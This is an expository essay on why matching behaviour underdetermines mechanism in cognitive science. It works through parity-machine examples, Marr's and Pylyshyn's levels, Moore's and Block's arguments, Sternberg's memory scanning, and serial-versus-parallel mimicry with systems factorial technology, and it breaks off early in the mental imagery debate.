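# Why matching behaviour cannot settle the algorithm, representations or architecture behind a cognitive capacity

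## What matching behaviour means and what it leaves open

Cognitive scientists explain mental abilities, which they call cognitive capacities, by describing the information processing that produces them. Examples include recognising a digit seen a moment ago and sorting animals into kinds. Nobody can watch the processing directly, so most of the evidence comes from behaviour. Researchers record people's choices, errors and response times as they answer questions on a screen. They then write a model, usually a computer program or a set of equations, and compare its outputs with the recorded behaviour. Behavioural fit is how closely the two match.

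Very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so a program that makes the same choices and errors as people, and slows down where they do, may still work differently from them. Modellers call it mimicry when one model makes the same predictions as another that has a different mechanism. Mimicry is a problem for a process model, which claims to describe the steps that produce the behaviour as well as its pattern, but not for an equation meant only to forecast how long people will take.

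### One function, two machines

Imagine a sealed box with a button and a small display. The display shows "even" at the start, "odd" after one press, "even" after two, and so on. The box may contain a machine with two internal states, which each press swaps. Or it may contain a machine with four states that counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and then goes back to 0, showing "even" in states 0 and 2 and "odd" in states 1 and 3. Someone could press both buttons a million times and the displays would never disagree. Four is an even number, so dropping multiples of four from a count cannot change whether it is odd. (A machine that counted in threes would give itself away at the third press.)

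The two boxes compute the same function, which is the mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of how it is computed. They use different algorithms, the step-by-step procedures for computing the function. Each algorithm also needs a representation, an internal form for the information. The four-state machine, for example, could hold its count as two binary digits or as the position of a notched wheel. Each algorithm runs on an architecture, the fixed organisation that determines which basic operations exist, which of them can happen at once and what limits them. A device that can change two binary digits together has a different architecture from one that must change them one at a time.

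These distinctions overlap with a scheme that the vision scientist David Marr published in 1982. Marr held that a full account of an information-processing device needs three levels of analysis. The computational level specifies what the device computes and why, the level of representation and algorithm specifies how it does so, and the implementation level covers the physical parts. In Marr's example of an adding machine, the fact that the machine adds numbers belongs to the computational level, while its use of Arabic, Roman or binary numerals belongs to the algorithmic level. *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) defends the view that each level makes a separate contribution.

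Bechtel and Shagrir argue that why a device computes a particular function deserves more attention than it usually gets. Their example is a brainstem circuit that turns signals about the eye's velocity into signals about its position. The circuit performs mathematical integration, which is the right operation because position is the integral of velocity. Similarly, if the box's button works a hallway lamp, the box needs to track whether the number of presses is odd or even, because the lamp alternates between on and off. But this explanation fits the two-state and four-state machines equally well, so someone could know exactly what the box computes, and why, without knowing which machine it contains.

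Michael Dawson's *Levelling the Field* (LibreTexts) adds an architectural level to Marr's levels, concerned with which primitive capabilities an algorithm is built from. This addition owes much to Zenon Pylyshyn, who supplied the terms weak and strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they do so by the same algorithm on the same architecture. Strong equivalence requires the same architecture because, as Pylyshyn (1988) explained in *Rules and Representations*, two systems can run the same algorithm only if they share the same basic operations. One computer can imitate another's basic operations in software and run the algorithm on top, but Pylyshyn argued that strong equivalence then holds for the imitated machine, not the one imitating it.

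The boxes are weakly but not strongly equivalent. In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, the philosopher Buller tests for strong equivalence by checking whether every intermediate state of one procedure corresponds to exactly one state of the other, with the transitions preserved. The boxes fail this test because the "even" state of the two-state machine would have to correspond to both 0 and 2.

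The philosopher Owen Flanagan suggested that it often does not matter which mechanism produces a behaviour, and that any functionally equivalent description compatible with the evidence should count as a genuine explanation. His example was a computer that either adds *n* at the end of a calculation or adds 2*n* − *n*. Buller objects that the two descriptions are hypotheses about the states the computer passes through, and that they cannot both be true of it. This objection seems right if the aim is to explain how a capacity works, but either description is enough for someone who only wants to predict the output.

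### What response times add

So far the only evidence considered has been the system's output. Psychologists can also measure response times, which seem to offer evidence about the procedure that produces the output, since different procedures should take different amounts of time.

Suppose the four-state machine holds its count as two binary digits and can change only one digit at a time. Going from 00 to 01 takes one change, but going from 01 to 10 takes two. Every second press should therefore take longer. The two-state machine changes a single digit on every press, so its presses should all take the same time.

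| Presses | Display | Two-state machine | Four-state machine, ordinary binary | Four-state machine, reordered code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | even | 0 | 00 | 00 |
| 1 | odd | 1 | 01 (one change) | 01 (one change) |
| 2 | even | 0 | 10 (two changes) | 11 (one change) |
| 3 | odd | 1 | 11 (one change) | 10 (one change) |
| 4 | even | 0 | 00 (two changes) | 00 (one change) |

Suppose an experimenter finds that even-numbered presses do take 50 milliseconds longer. The four-state machine would produce this pattern, but so would the two-state machine if switching from 1 to 0 took 50 milliseconds longer than switching from 0 to 1. Equal times would not settle the question either. The last column shows a four-state machine that would produce them because it writes its counts in a different order, so that every press changes one digit (its display shows "odd" whenever the two digits differ). An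 architecture that changed both digits at once would also make the times equal, without any change of code.

Timing can distinguish between the machines only when combined with a claim about how long each internal step takes. Such a claim is an auxiliary assumption, which the model needs to make predictions but which isn't part of its central idea.

Buller turns this into a general argument. A computational theory describes abstract steps, but only physical processes take time. Suppose one theory implies that problem A needs more steps than problem B, a rival theory implies the reverse, and people take longer to solve A. A defender of the rival theory can reply that B does need more steps, but that they run on faster neural machinery. Buller concludes that researchers must work out which kinds of brain state carry out which kinds of computational step, and so cannot study algorithms apart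 from the brain.

Buller allows one partial exception. If solving A involves every step needed for B and some more, and each kind of step always runs on the same kind of brain process, then A must take longer, whatever the actual durations are. Experimenters often try to create this situation, so Buller's conclusion is a little stronger than working practice requires. But the exception still depends on an assumption about step times, though a weaker one.

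Pylyshyn accepts reaction times more readily, treating them as an index of how much computation has taken place. If two theories predict the same times, one from a separate equation and the other from the number of operations performed, he thinks any psychologist would prefer the second. He is probably right, but that only favours theories that explain their timing over theories that merely state it. It doesn't help us choose between rivals when the times follow from the operations in both, as they do for both boxes.

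The other obvious sources of evidence are also limited. Buller points out that error rates cannot distinguish between models that already reproduce people's errors. Asking people to think aloud doesn't reveal the elementary steps, which are far below the level anyone can report. For example, a person solving a logic problem may notice that a rule applies, but many different procedures could have led them to notice it.

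### Moore's sealed machines

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore worked out what an experimenter can and cannot learn about a machine by choosing its inputs and reading its outputs, without looking inside. His machines have a finite number of states, and each input moves the machine to a definite next state.

Moore proved that for any machine and any finished experiment on it, even one that used several copies, some other machine would have given exactly the same results but could be told apart by a further experiment. If the experimenter stopped after pressing the odd-even box's button 1,000 times, one such machine would have 1,001 states, one for each count from 0 to 1,000, and would stay at "even" from then on. It would first give a wrong answer on press 1,001. A machine with two more states would get that press right and first go wrong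 on press 1,003.

Suppose an experimenter knows how many states a machine has and what its possible inputs and outputs are. Suppose also that the machine can get from any state to any other, and that no two of its states behave alike. Moore also showed that a single experiment of finite length will then distinguish the machine from all others meeting the same description, except those that differ only in the names of their states. The length he allowed for grows explosively with the number of states.

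The one-button box shows how a limit on the number of states lets us learn the whole function from a finite record. A machine with at most 100 states must return to an earlier state within 100 presses, and after that it can only repeat the same loop. If the display has been right from the start through press 100, it will be right on every later press.

But it does not rule out the four-state machine, which also passes. Moore's conditions exclude that machine by stipulation because its states 0 and 2 behave alike, as do 1 and 3, and merging each pair gives the two-state machine. His theorem therefore identifies the smallest machine that produces the behaviour. Nothing guarantees that a brain is the smallest machine that produces its behaviour. Buller makes the same objection to preferring the simpler algorithm. He points to a 1966 experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg, in which people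 seemed to search a memorised list of digits to the end even after finding the one they were looking for.

Behavioural data can fail to single out one machine for three reasons that are easily confused. The first is that there are too few data. The 1,001-state rival survives only because the experimenter stopped, and more presses will rule it out. The second is that the rivals are equivalent under all possible data of the kind in use, as the two-state and four-state machines are under button presses, so more presses cannot distinguish them. The third is that nobody has limited the set of candidates, so each time a rival is ruled out, a slightly larger one can replace it. The presses cannot supply that limit, but anatomy or a theory of what brains can do perhaps could. Identifiability is modellers' term for whether a given kind of data could in principle single out one model, or one value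 of a model's parameter, from a stated set. The answer can change if either the kind of data or the set changes.

### The lookup table

The most extreme alternative to any theory of a capacity is a list of outputs for each case. For the box, the list would pair no presses with "even", one press with "odd", and so on, up to whatever number of presses the builder thought sufficient. At each press, the device would compute only its place in the list.

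The philosopher Ned Block applied this idea to conversation in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). A typed conversation of limited length can go only a finite number of ways. Block imagined a machine in which programmers had stored every such conversation where the machine's replies are sensible. Whenever the human types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Its replies would be as sensible as a person's, but it would only be looking them up. Block concluded that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet process information differently, and that whether they are intelligent depends on that processing.

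*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than to the nature of its inner processes. This disagreement is about what intelligence is. Anyone trying to infer a mechanism needs only the narrower point that looking up an answer and working it out are different processes, which is hard to deny whatever one calls intelligent.

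No one could build Block's machine. Even a box with two buttons would need a table of more than 10³⁰ entries to cover every sequence of up to 100 presses. Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle, but psychologists can still reject the table as a theory of people because a brain could not hold it. That reason is based on the brain's architecture, not on the quality of the table's answers.

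### How modellers score a fit

People make mistakes, and their answers vary from one occasion to the next. A model of their behaviour therefore assigns a probability to each possible response, and researchers usually measure its fit by the probability it assigned to the responses people gave.

Suppose a person watches a light flash and reports whether the number of flashes was odd or even, and gets 90 of 100 trials right. A model that expects a correct answer with probability 0.9 gives each correct trial a probability of 0.9 and each error 0.1. Multiplying all 100 numbers gives the likelihood of the data under the model. The product is tiny, so modellers take its logarithm, which turns the multiplication into a sum:

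log-likelihood = 90 × ln 0.9 + 10 × ln 0.1 ≈ −32.5

A model that guesses at random scores 100 × ln 0.5, or about −69.3. Scores closer to zero mean a better fit, so the first model fits much better than random guessing.

A model with more adjustable numbers, or parameters, can nearly always fit the data more closely, partly by fitting accidents in the data. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, penalises each extra parameter. It is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, and lower is better. The first model has one parameter, its accuracy, and an AIC of about 67.0. A second model has separate accuracies for odd and even trials. If the person got 46 of 50 right on one kind and 44 of 50 on the other, the log-likelihood improves to −32.3, but the extra parameter raises the AIC to 68.6, so AIC favours the first model. AIC roughly estimates which model would better predict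 new data from the same source.

Neither log-likelihood nor AIC can distinguish the two machines. If each works perfectly inside but misreports its answer one time in ten, both assign the same probability to every response. Each has one parameter, so they get the same log-likelihood and the same AIC. AIC penalises adjustable parameters but not the number of internal states in a mechanism. It also does not measure how strongly a good score supports a model, which depends on how many other results the model could have fitted.

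Real models seldom match each other so exactly, but auxiliary assumptions can make their behaviour similar. Cooper and Peebles (2015), in *Beyond Single-Level Accounts*, describe a 2003 study in which Cooper, Peter Yule and John Fox had people diagnose virtual patients. On each trial, participants could ask about symptoms before naming a disease, and they learned from feedback which symptoms went with which disease. The researchers then built three kinds of model. One updated probabilities by Bayes' rule, one strengthened and weakened associations, and one formed and tested hypotheses.

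All three models reproduced the main effects in people's behaviour, but each needed its own additional assumptions. The Bayesian model had to start from low probabilities linking symptoms to diseases and choose its questions with a bias towards confirming what it already favoured. The associative model needed strongly negative starting links and some noise, which made recent trials count for more. The hypothesis-testing model needed a confirming strategy and a working memory that faded with time. Cooper and Peebles conclude that a Bayesian model can be made to mimic an associative one by choosing suitable starting assumptions, and vice versa. This is weaker than the equivalence of the two boxes, because the three models matched only the key effects of one task. A different task, or independent evidence about how fast memory fades, might still have distinguished them.

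### If the data were perfect

Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021) proved in *How hard is cognitive science?* that even plenty of clean data would not readily lead to the right theory. They imagined a scientist who has a list of situations paired with observed behaviours, free of any error in measurement or interpretation, and some background assumptions about the kind of system under study. The scientist's task is to write a description, no longer than some limit, of a function consistent with the list. In a second version of the task, the scientist has to provide an algorithm.

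If the length of the description is unlimited, the problem is uncomputable for some of the languages in which a scientist might write theories, so no procedure solves every case. This holds even when the system under study computes only easy functions. Limiting the length makes the problem computable, but for some languages it remains intractable, meaning that no procedure solves every case in a time that grows reasonably with the amount of data. Rich and colleagues give the example of a procedure whose running time doubles with each added observation. For 100 observations it would need about 10³⁰ steps, and fewer than 10¹⁸ seconds have passed since the universe began. Checking a proposed explanation against the data, however, is tractable. The results for functions and for algorithms are similar, but solving one task does not automatically solve the other.

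Finding an explanation is still intractable even if it only has to be consistent with half the data. It is also intractable when the system has few internal states and follows simple rules, much like the odd-even box.

These results concern general procedures and their worst cases. A particular capacity, studied with a good guess about its architecture, may still be manageable, as the odd-even box obviously is. The scientist in the proofs also receives a fixed list of observations, whereas much of the skill in psychology lies in using the results of one experiment to choose the next. Rich and colleagues advise distrusting any fixed recipe for getting from data to theory and letting different researchers search in different ways. They do not conclude that the work is hopeless. The difficulty they identified is separate from mimicry, because even if exactly one acceptable theory fitted the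 data, someone would still have to find it.

### Is this a special problem?

Philosophers have long argued that evidence never fully determines a theory in any science. The encyclopedia entry *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes two forms of the claim. In the holist form, a failed prediction does not show which of several assumptions was wrong. In the contrastive form, the evidence that supports one theory supports some rival about equally well. Both forms apply to the boxes. When a timing prediction fails, the fault may lie with the algorithm or with the assumed step times. The two-state and four-state machines are contrastive rivals that the behavioural evidence supports exactly equally.

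Rich and colleagues say in a footnote that the identifiability problem in cognitive science is a special case of this ordinary underdetermination. Chomsky held a similar view for different reasons. According to Pylyshyn, Chomsky thought the mere possibility of a theory no one has yet formulated was no more reason to doubt a mental representation than to doubt a hypothesis in physics.

Pylyshyn sides with Chomsky against the sceptics, but he does think cognitive theories are distinctive. Physicists can write classical mechanics in Newton's form or Hamilton's without implying that the planets use either one. By contrast, a theory that a person follows a certain procedure implies that something in the person corresponds to the theory's steps and symbols. Two such theories can therefore predict all the same outputs and still differ on a matter of fact.

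A second difference is the evidence on which the rivals are supposed to match. In the general argument, they match on all the evidence there could ever be. Chomsky objected that nobody can say what that would include, since no observation can be ruled out in advance as irrelevant. The boxes match only on button presses and displays, and one can prove that they do. The proof does not cover other evidence, such as how much current each box draws or what happens to the display when someone cuts a wire. In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson argued that behaviour could not settle the form of mental images, and Pylyshyn accused him of overlooking this difference between a system's input-output behaviour and the rest of the evidence about it.

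## Is memory searched one item at a time or all at once?

Suppose someone memorises the digits 4, 9 and 2 and then sees a 9. Deciding that it was on the list takes about half a second, too little time for anyone to notice how they did it. They might compare the 9 with each remembered digit in turn, which is serial processing, or with all three at once, which is parallel processing. Parallel comparisons overlap in time but need not finish together. Whether the search is serial or parallel is a question about architecture, because it concerns which operations can run at once.

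### Sternberg's straight line

Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, tried to use response times to determine whether people search memory one item at a time or all at once. On each trial, a participant saw between one and six different digits, one after another, for 1.2 seconds each. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. The participant pulled one lever if the digit had been on the list and another if it had not, then tried to recall the whole list in order. The eight people whose data Sternberg reported pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3 percent of trials, so nearly all the evidence came from their response times.

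Average response time rose by 37.9 milliseconds for each extra digit, from a baseline of 397 milliseconds. A straight line accounted for 99.4 percent of the variation in average time between list lengths. In a second experiment, six other people kept the same list of one, two or four digits in mind over many trials, and response time rose by almost the same amount, 38.3 milliseconds per digit.

Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one by one. On this account, each extra digit adds one comparison, which takes 38 milliseconds on average, and the baseline covers everything else, such as seeing the test digit and moving the hand. The scan would be about four times as fast as people can silently name digits, so he did not think it was the silent rehearsal that participants reported.

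By comparing "yes" and "no" trials, Sternberg also concluded that the search is exhaustive, meaning that it continues to the end of the list even after a match. A "no" requires a comparison with every digit on the list. If the search stopped at a match, a "yes" on a list of *s* digits would require only (*s* + 1)/2 comparisons on average, or 3.5 for a list of six. The line for "yes" trials should then be half as steep as the line for "no" trials, but the two were about equally steep. For lists of two to six digits, their slopes differed by 3.1 milliseconds per digit, with a standard error of 3.2.

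Sternberg pointed out that scanning the whole list even after a match, though it seems wasteful, could save time if checking for a match is slow and interrupts the scan. Suppose a check takes 100 milliseconds. Scanning six digits and checking once at the end takes 6 × 38 + 100 = 328 milliseconds. Checking after every comparison and stopping at the match takes 3.5 × 138 = 483 milliseconds on average.

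Sternberg also considered parallel search, in which all the comparisons start together. If the response waits for the slowest comparison, longer lists will take longer, just as a larger group of friends usually takes longer to assemble. But each additional item adds less to the expected wait. Statisticians had worked out the maximum rate at which the average slowest time can grow when the individual times are independent. Sternberg's response times grew faster than that, so he rejected parallel search with independent comparison times.

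### A parallel search with the same line

This argument rules out parallel search only if capacity is unlimited, so that each comparison runs at the same speed however many others are under way. Parallel comparisons could instead share a limited capacity and slow one another down. Several researchers soon noticed this gap, as Townsend (1990) recounts in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*. In 1971 and 1972, Townsend showed that serial and parallel models can each reproduce the other's relation between list length and response time.

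Similarly, downloading four files over a fixed-speed internet connection takes the same total time whether they download one after another or all at once. Files that download at once have to share the connection's speed.

To see how exact the mimicry can be, suppose that each comparison in the serial model takes an exponentially distributed time with rate *v*, so an unfinished comparison is equally likely to finish in the next instant however long it has been running. Each comparison takes 1/*v* on average, which we can set to 38 milliseconds. Four comparisons in a row then take 152 milliseconds on average.

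In the parallel model, all the unfinished comparisons share the same total rate equally. While *k* of them remain, each runs at rate *v*/*k*. The rate at which one or another of them finishes is the sum of their rates:

*k* × (*v*/*k*) = *v*

The average wait for the next completion is therefore 38 milliseconds, as in the serial model. When a comparison finishes, the other *k* − 1 speed up to *v*/(*k* − 1) each, so their rates again add up to *v*. Comparing four digits takes four such waits, or 152 milliseconds on average. The waits are independent and have the same distribution in both models, so the total times do too, and collecting more response times in Sternberg's task would not distinguish the models.

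| Digits on the list | Serial (ms) | Parallel, shared capacity (ms) | Parallel, unlimited capacity (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 2 | 76 | 76 | 57 |
| 3 | 114 | 114 | 70 |
| 4 | 152 | 152 | 79 |
| 6 | 228 | 228 | 93 |

The last column shows the kind of model Sternberg did rule out. With unlimited capacity, four comparisons each run at the full rate *v*, so the first completion comes at rate 4*v*, the next at 3*v*, then 2*v* and *v*. The average waits are 9.5, 12.7, 19 and 38 milliseconds, which add up to 79. The curve flattens as the list grows, roughly following the logarithm of the list's length. Sternberg found that his averages departed from a logarithmic curve in both experiments.

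Comparing "yes" and "no" trials doesn't distinguish the two kinds of search either. In the shared-capacity model, every unfinished comparison is equally likely to finish next, so the digits finish in random order, as they do in a serial search that takes them in random order. If both searches stop at a match, each has a "yes" line half as steep as its "no" line. If both continue to the end, each has equal slopes. Sternberg's equal slopes are therefore evidence about when the search stops, not about how many comparisons run at once. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, note that researchers have often confused architecture with the stopping rule, with capacity and with dependence between the items.

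The exponential distribution makes the algebra easy, but theorems from 1976 and 1977 established equivalences between much wider classes of serial and parallel models. Townsend stresses that the models match in their mathematical description of the response times. But a parallel machine built of gears or neurons would still be doing several things at once. The two searches give the same answers, as the two-state and four-state boxes do, but their timing matches too.

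### What a slope can show

Townsend (2016), in *A Note on Drawing Conclusions in the Study of Visual Search*, argues that slopes mainly measure capacity. A rising line shows that more items put more strain on the system, which could happen in a serial search or in a parallel search with limited capacity, so it is poor evidence that the search is serial. A flat line is good evidence against serial search, because a serial search could produce one only by speeding up each comparison in exact proportion to the number of items, getting through six digits in the time it takes for one. Townsend considers this biologically and psychologically unrealistic.

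Even a flat line doesn't always rule out serial search. In some visual searches the target "pops out" of the display, as a red dot does among green ones, and people find it equally fast however many other items there are. The Psychonomic Society's *"Popout" and the Airbus A380* describes a comparison by Moran and colleagues in which a serial model outperformed a parallel one even on this task. A serial model can fit the flat line because the target is so conspicuous that attention goes to it first. The argument from flat lines to parallel search therefore assumes that nothing guides the search to the right item. But something has to register the conspicuous item before attention reaches it, and if that happens across the whole display at once, part of the process is parallel. It is less clear what could guide a memory search in this way.

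Many psychologists continued to treat response times that rise with the number of items as a sign of serial search, often because they considered the serial explanation simpler. Townsend replies that simplicity is hard to measure and can favour the parallel explanation. With practice, some searches that used to slow down as items were added come to take almost the same time however many there are. A serial theorist has to say that people switched from serial to parallel processing, whereas a parallel theorist can say that the same system gained capacity. Other researchers argued that their theory covered so many findings that the ambiguity no longer mattered. Townsend welcomes broad theories and converging evidence, but thinks that several of these theories never properly resolved the serial-parallel question, even though the interpretation of their data depended on it.

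Since the data cannot distinguish serial from parallel search, one could also call the search serial by convention. Townsend objects that such conventions soon turn into accepted facts. Later researchers forget that serial search was only a convention and build on it as though it were established.

Sternberg had a better case than most because he looked at more than the straight line. Townsend credits him with also examining cumulants, a set of statistics that includes the mean, the variance and further measures of a distribution's shape. When independent durations are added together, their cumulants add too. So if each extra digit adds another independent comparison of the same kind, it should raise both the mean and the variance by constant amounts. Many parallel models would fail this test, but the shared-capacity model passes it because its total times have exactly the same distribution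 as the serial model's.

In his 1966 paper, Sternberg also mentioned that giving people irrelevant material to hold in memory did not change the relation between list length and response time. This is a problem for the idea that everything in memory draws on one shared capacity. A parallel theorist can reasonably answer that only the comparisons draw on it, but this is an extra assumption introduced to fit the result.

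The serial account also more easily explains a slope that stays the same when the procedure changes, such as when people respond in a different way, because the same comparisons should take the same time. Townsend grants that a parallel model built to mimic the serial one explains this less naturally, but he warns that expecting a constant slope is itself an extra theoretical assumption. A constant slope favours serial search a little. It would favour it more if the parallel model were contrived, but a fixed capacity shared among the current tasks is a fairly ordinary idea.

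Townsend also doubts that the lines are always straight. He thinks logarithmic curves may better fit much of the published data on memory search. If so, parallel search with unlimited capacity could again explain those experiments, although Sternberg's original averages count against it.

### Changing the difficulty instead of the number

One way to test for parallel processing is to show people displays made up entirely of targets and let them respond as soon as they find one. If the search is parallel with unlimited capacity, more targets should mean faster responses, because the fastest of six comparisons usually beats the fastest of two. A serial search can stop after its first comparison, so the number of targets shouldn't matter. Townsend judged in 1990 that such experiments mostly supported parallel processing, but they had used visual displays. The test also has the same weakness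 as the slope. In the shared-capacity model, the first comparison finishes at rate *v* however many targets there are, so this model also predicts constant response times.

Researchers can instead keep the number of items fixed and change how hard each one is to process. This approach grew out of Sternberg's 1969 additive factors method. Suppose that a task consists of two consecutive stages and that an experimenter can slow each stage without affecting the other, an assumption called selective influence. Slowing both stages should then delay the response by the sum of the two separate delays. If the total delay differs from this sum, Sternberg's method implies that the two changes affected the same stage. The method could not identify parallel processes, because it assumed that all stages were serial.

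Townsend, Richard Schweickert and others later worked out what various parallel systems would do under the same treatment. The resulting set of methods is called systems factorial technology. In its simplest form there are two items, each of which can be hard (H) or easy (E), which makes four conditions. The mean interaction contrast, or MIC, is calculated from the average response times:

MIC = (HH − HE) − (EH − EE)

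Here HE is the average time when the first item is hard and the second is easy, and the other terms are read the same way. The first bracket is the delay from making the second item hard when the first is already hard. The second bracket is the same delay when the first item is easy. If the two delays are equal, the MIC is zero.

Suppose an easy comparison always takes 40 milliseconds and a hard one always takes 70. A serial search that has to process both items takes 80 milliseconds when both are easy, 110 when one is hard and 140 when both are hard. Each hard item adds 30 milliseconds, so the MIC is zero. A parallel search that has to process both items finishes when the slower comparison does, so it takes 40 milliseconds if both are easy and 70 if at least one is hard. Once one item is hard, making the other hard adds no time, so the MIC is −30.

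In some tasks either item is enough for an answer, so the search can stop after one. Another possibility is coactive processing, in which evidence from both items adds to a single total and the person responds when the total is high enough. The last row of the table is based on an assumed threshold of 120 units, with an easy item supplying two units per millisecond and a hard item supplying one.

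| Type of search | Both easy (ms) | One hard (ms) | Both hard (ms) | MIC (ms) | Survivor interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, processes both | 80 | 110 | 140 | 0 | Negative, then positive by the same area |
| Serial, stops after one (random order) | 40 | 55 on average | 70 | 0 | Zero throughout |
| Parallel, processes both | 40 | 70 | 70 | −30 | Negative throughout |
| Parallel, stops after one | 40 | 40 | 70 | +30 | Positive throughout |
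| Coactive | 30 | 40 | 60 | +10 | Negative, then positive by a larger area |

The last column refers to a more detailed measure, which uses the whole distribution of response times. Let S(*t*) be the proportion of responses that people have not yet made at time *t*. The survivor interaction contrast, or SIC, combines these proportions in the same way as the MIC combines averages:

SIC(*t*) = [S_HH(*t*) − S_HE(*t*)] − [S_EH(*t*) − S_EE(*t*)]

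In the serial search that processes both items, only the responses to two easy items have been made between 80 and 110 milliseconds, so the SIC is (1 − 1) − (1 − 0) = −1. Between 110 and 140 milliseconds, only the responses to two hard items are still to come, so the SIC is (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = +1. Real comparison times vary, which turns these steps into a smooth dip followed by a rise. The total area under the curve equals the MIC. The SIC can separate cases that the MIC cannot. For example, it can distinguish the two serial searches from each other, and coactive processing from a parallel search that stops after one item.

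### Five people and two nonsense words

In *Double jeopardy in inferring cognitive processes*, Fific (2014) reanalysed a memory-search experiment that he had helped to run. Five people each did about 5,600 trials. On each trial they memorised two three-letter nonsense words, then saw a test word 0.7 or 2 seconds later and judged whether it was one of the two. Each word was made from one of two groups of similar-sounding Serbian consonants. A remembered word was harder to rule out if it came from the same group as the test word. Fific analysed only the trials where the correct answer was "no", which people could not give safely without checking both words.

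| Person | MIC after 0.7 s (ms) | Fific's reading | MIC after 2 s (ms) | Fific's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12 | Serial | +7 | Serial |
| 2 | −5 | Serial | −21 | Serial |
| 3 | −37 | Parallel | −43 | Parallel |
| 4 | +15 | Serial | −27 | Parallel |
| 5 | +10 | Serial | −36 | Parallel |

Person 3 seems to have searched in parallel at both delays, while persons 4 and 5 switched from serial to parallel search when the delay was longer. Fific read a contrast as serial when it did not differ significantly from zero, but this is weak evidence because noisy data can hide a real interaction. Person 2's contrast of −21 narrowly missed the usual threshold. The survivor contrasts are more helpful, since a serial search through both words should produce a dip and then an equal rise. Most of the cases Fific read as serial showed roughly that shape, but person 2's curve at the longer delay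 was mostly negative, so parallel search may be the better explanation for it.

We cannot infer from these results how Sternberg's participants searched their lists of digits, because the materials were different and there were never more than two items. Sternberg has continued to defend serial exhaustive search, arguing that many of the findings against it come from procedures that look like his but produce different patterns of response times. Still, the experiment makes it doubtful that everyone searches memory in the same way.

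Averaging data from people who search differently can be misleading. Fific found that the averaged data from this experiment had a statistically significant MIC of −15, which pointed to parallel search for everyone, although he had read six of the ten individual cases as serial. An average can even point to a process that nobody used. If half of a group searches in parallel with an MIC of −30 and the other half processes coactively with an MIC of +30, the group's MIC is zero, as it would be if everyone searched serially.

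A straight-line plot is just as unreliable as evidence of serial search. Fific combined the memory data with two visual-search experiments, giving 26 cases, and plotted average response time against the number of easy items. Straight lines accounted for at least 97 percent of the variation in the group averages, so by the usual reasoning every case would be serial. The individual contrasts supported serial search in only 12 of the 26 cases.

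Sternberg's straight lines were also group averages. *Individual differences in Sternberg's memory scanning task* (2009) reports that people used different strategies in his task, including a search that stops at the match and one that resembles parallel search with limited resources. Only some participants showed exhaustive search, and only when they also had to recall the list. Sternberg's first experiment required recall after every trial. But this cannot fully explain his equal slopes, because he also found them in the second experiment, where people used one list for many trials.

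### Does each change affect only one item?

All of these readings depend on selective influence. If making the second word hard also slows the comparison with the first, the contrasts can be wrong. Fific checked whether responses were slowest when both items were hard, fastest when both were easy and in between when only one was hard. One of his 26 cases failed. In a visual search, one person took 619 milliseconds with two hard items but 623 with only the second one hard, and Fific declined to classify the case. When he averaged the two conditions with one hard item, the reversal no longer showed and the same data looked serial. The 4-millisecond reversal could easily be chance, but the example shows how a simpler design can hide a possible failure of selective influence.

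Passing the check is not enough, because the shared-capacity model passes it and still looks serial, even though it runs both comparisons at once. Suppose that an easy comparison needs 40 milliseconds of the system's full capacity and a hard one needs 70. When one of each starts together, both run at half speed. The easy one finishes after 80 milliseconds, when the hard one still needs 30 milliseconds at full capacity. The hard one then gets the full capacity and finishes at 110. Two easy comparisons take 80 milliseconds and two hard ones take 140. These are exactly the times in the serial row of the table, so the model passes the check, has an MIC of zero and produces the serial pattern in the SIC.

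Selective influence has failed here, but the response times don't show it. A hard comparison finishes at 110 milliseconds if its partner is easy and at 140 if its partner is hard, because a hard partner uses its share of the capacity for longer. Fific lists independence between the processes among the method's assumptions, and this model violates it. The factorial method can therefore identify some parallel searches that a slope would miss, including ones where each comparison runs more slowly when there are other items but keeps a fixed speed. But a serial result does not rule out a parallel search that gives the capacity freed by finished comparisons to those still running. A clearly negative MIC is better evidence, because no serial search can produce one if each change in difficulty affects only its own item.

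Interrupting the search might distinguish models that response times cannot. If a serial search stops suddenly, at most one item should be partly processed, whereas a parallel search may leave several in that state. Townsend describes a method for detecting this partial knowledge by asking for a second response about each item. Results from a pilot experiment were compatible with the loosest version of the serial hypothesis but hard to reconcile with stricter ones. However, a system that switches rapidly between items would also leave several partly processed, so it could look like a parallel search on this test.

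Recent work suggests that one person may use both serial and parallel processing in the same task. *Second-order facial features are processed analytically in composite faces* (Cheng and Little, 2025) applied the factorial method to schematic faces, which participants classified by the distance between the eyes and the height of the lips. Cheng and Little found no strong evidence of coactive processing, which this framework would predict if people perceived a face as a single whole, as psychologists often suppose. In the best-fitting model, people processed the top and bottom halves in parallel on some trials and serially on others. Splitting the face increased the proportion of serial trials.

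With mixtures like this, averaging can mislead even within a single person's data. If the searches in the first and third rows of the table each occurred on half the trials, the MIC would be −15. A researcher who assumed that every trial worked the same way would conclude that the person always searched in parallel.

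## Are mental images stored as pictures or as descriptions?

Many people say that they work out whether a horse's tail hangs below its knees by imagining a horse and looking. Psychologists on both sides of the dispute over mental images accepted that people have this experience, but disagreed about whether the representation behind it is something like a picture of a horse or a list of statements about one.

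Each part of a picture stands for a part of the thing pictured. Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) give the example of an imagined car, whose rear represents the rear of the real one. A phrase doesn't work like this, since the "my" in "my car" doesn't stand for any part of the car. Kosslyn's group compared a mental image, which they did not take to be a literal picture in the head, to the display that a computer generates on a screen from stored data. In their account, other processes act as a "mind's eye" that inspects the image.

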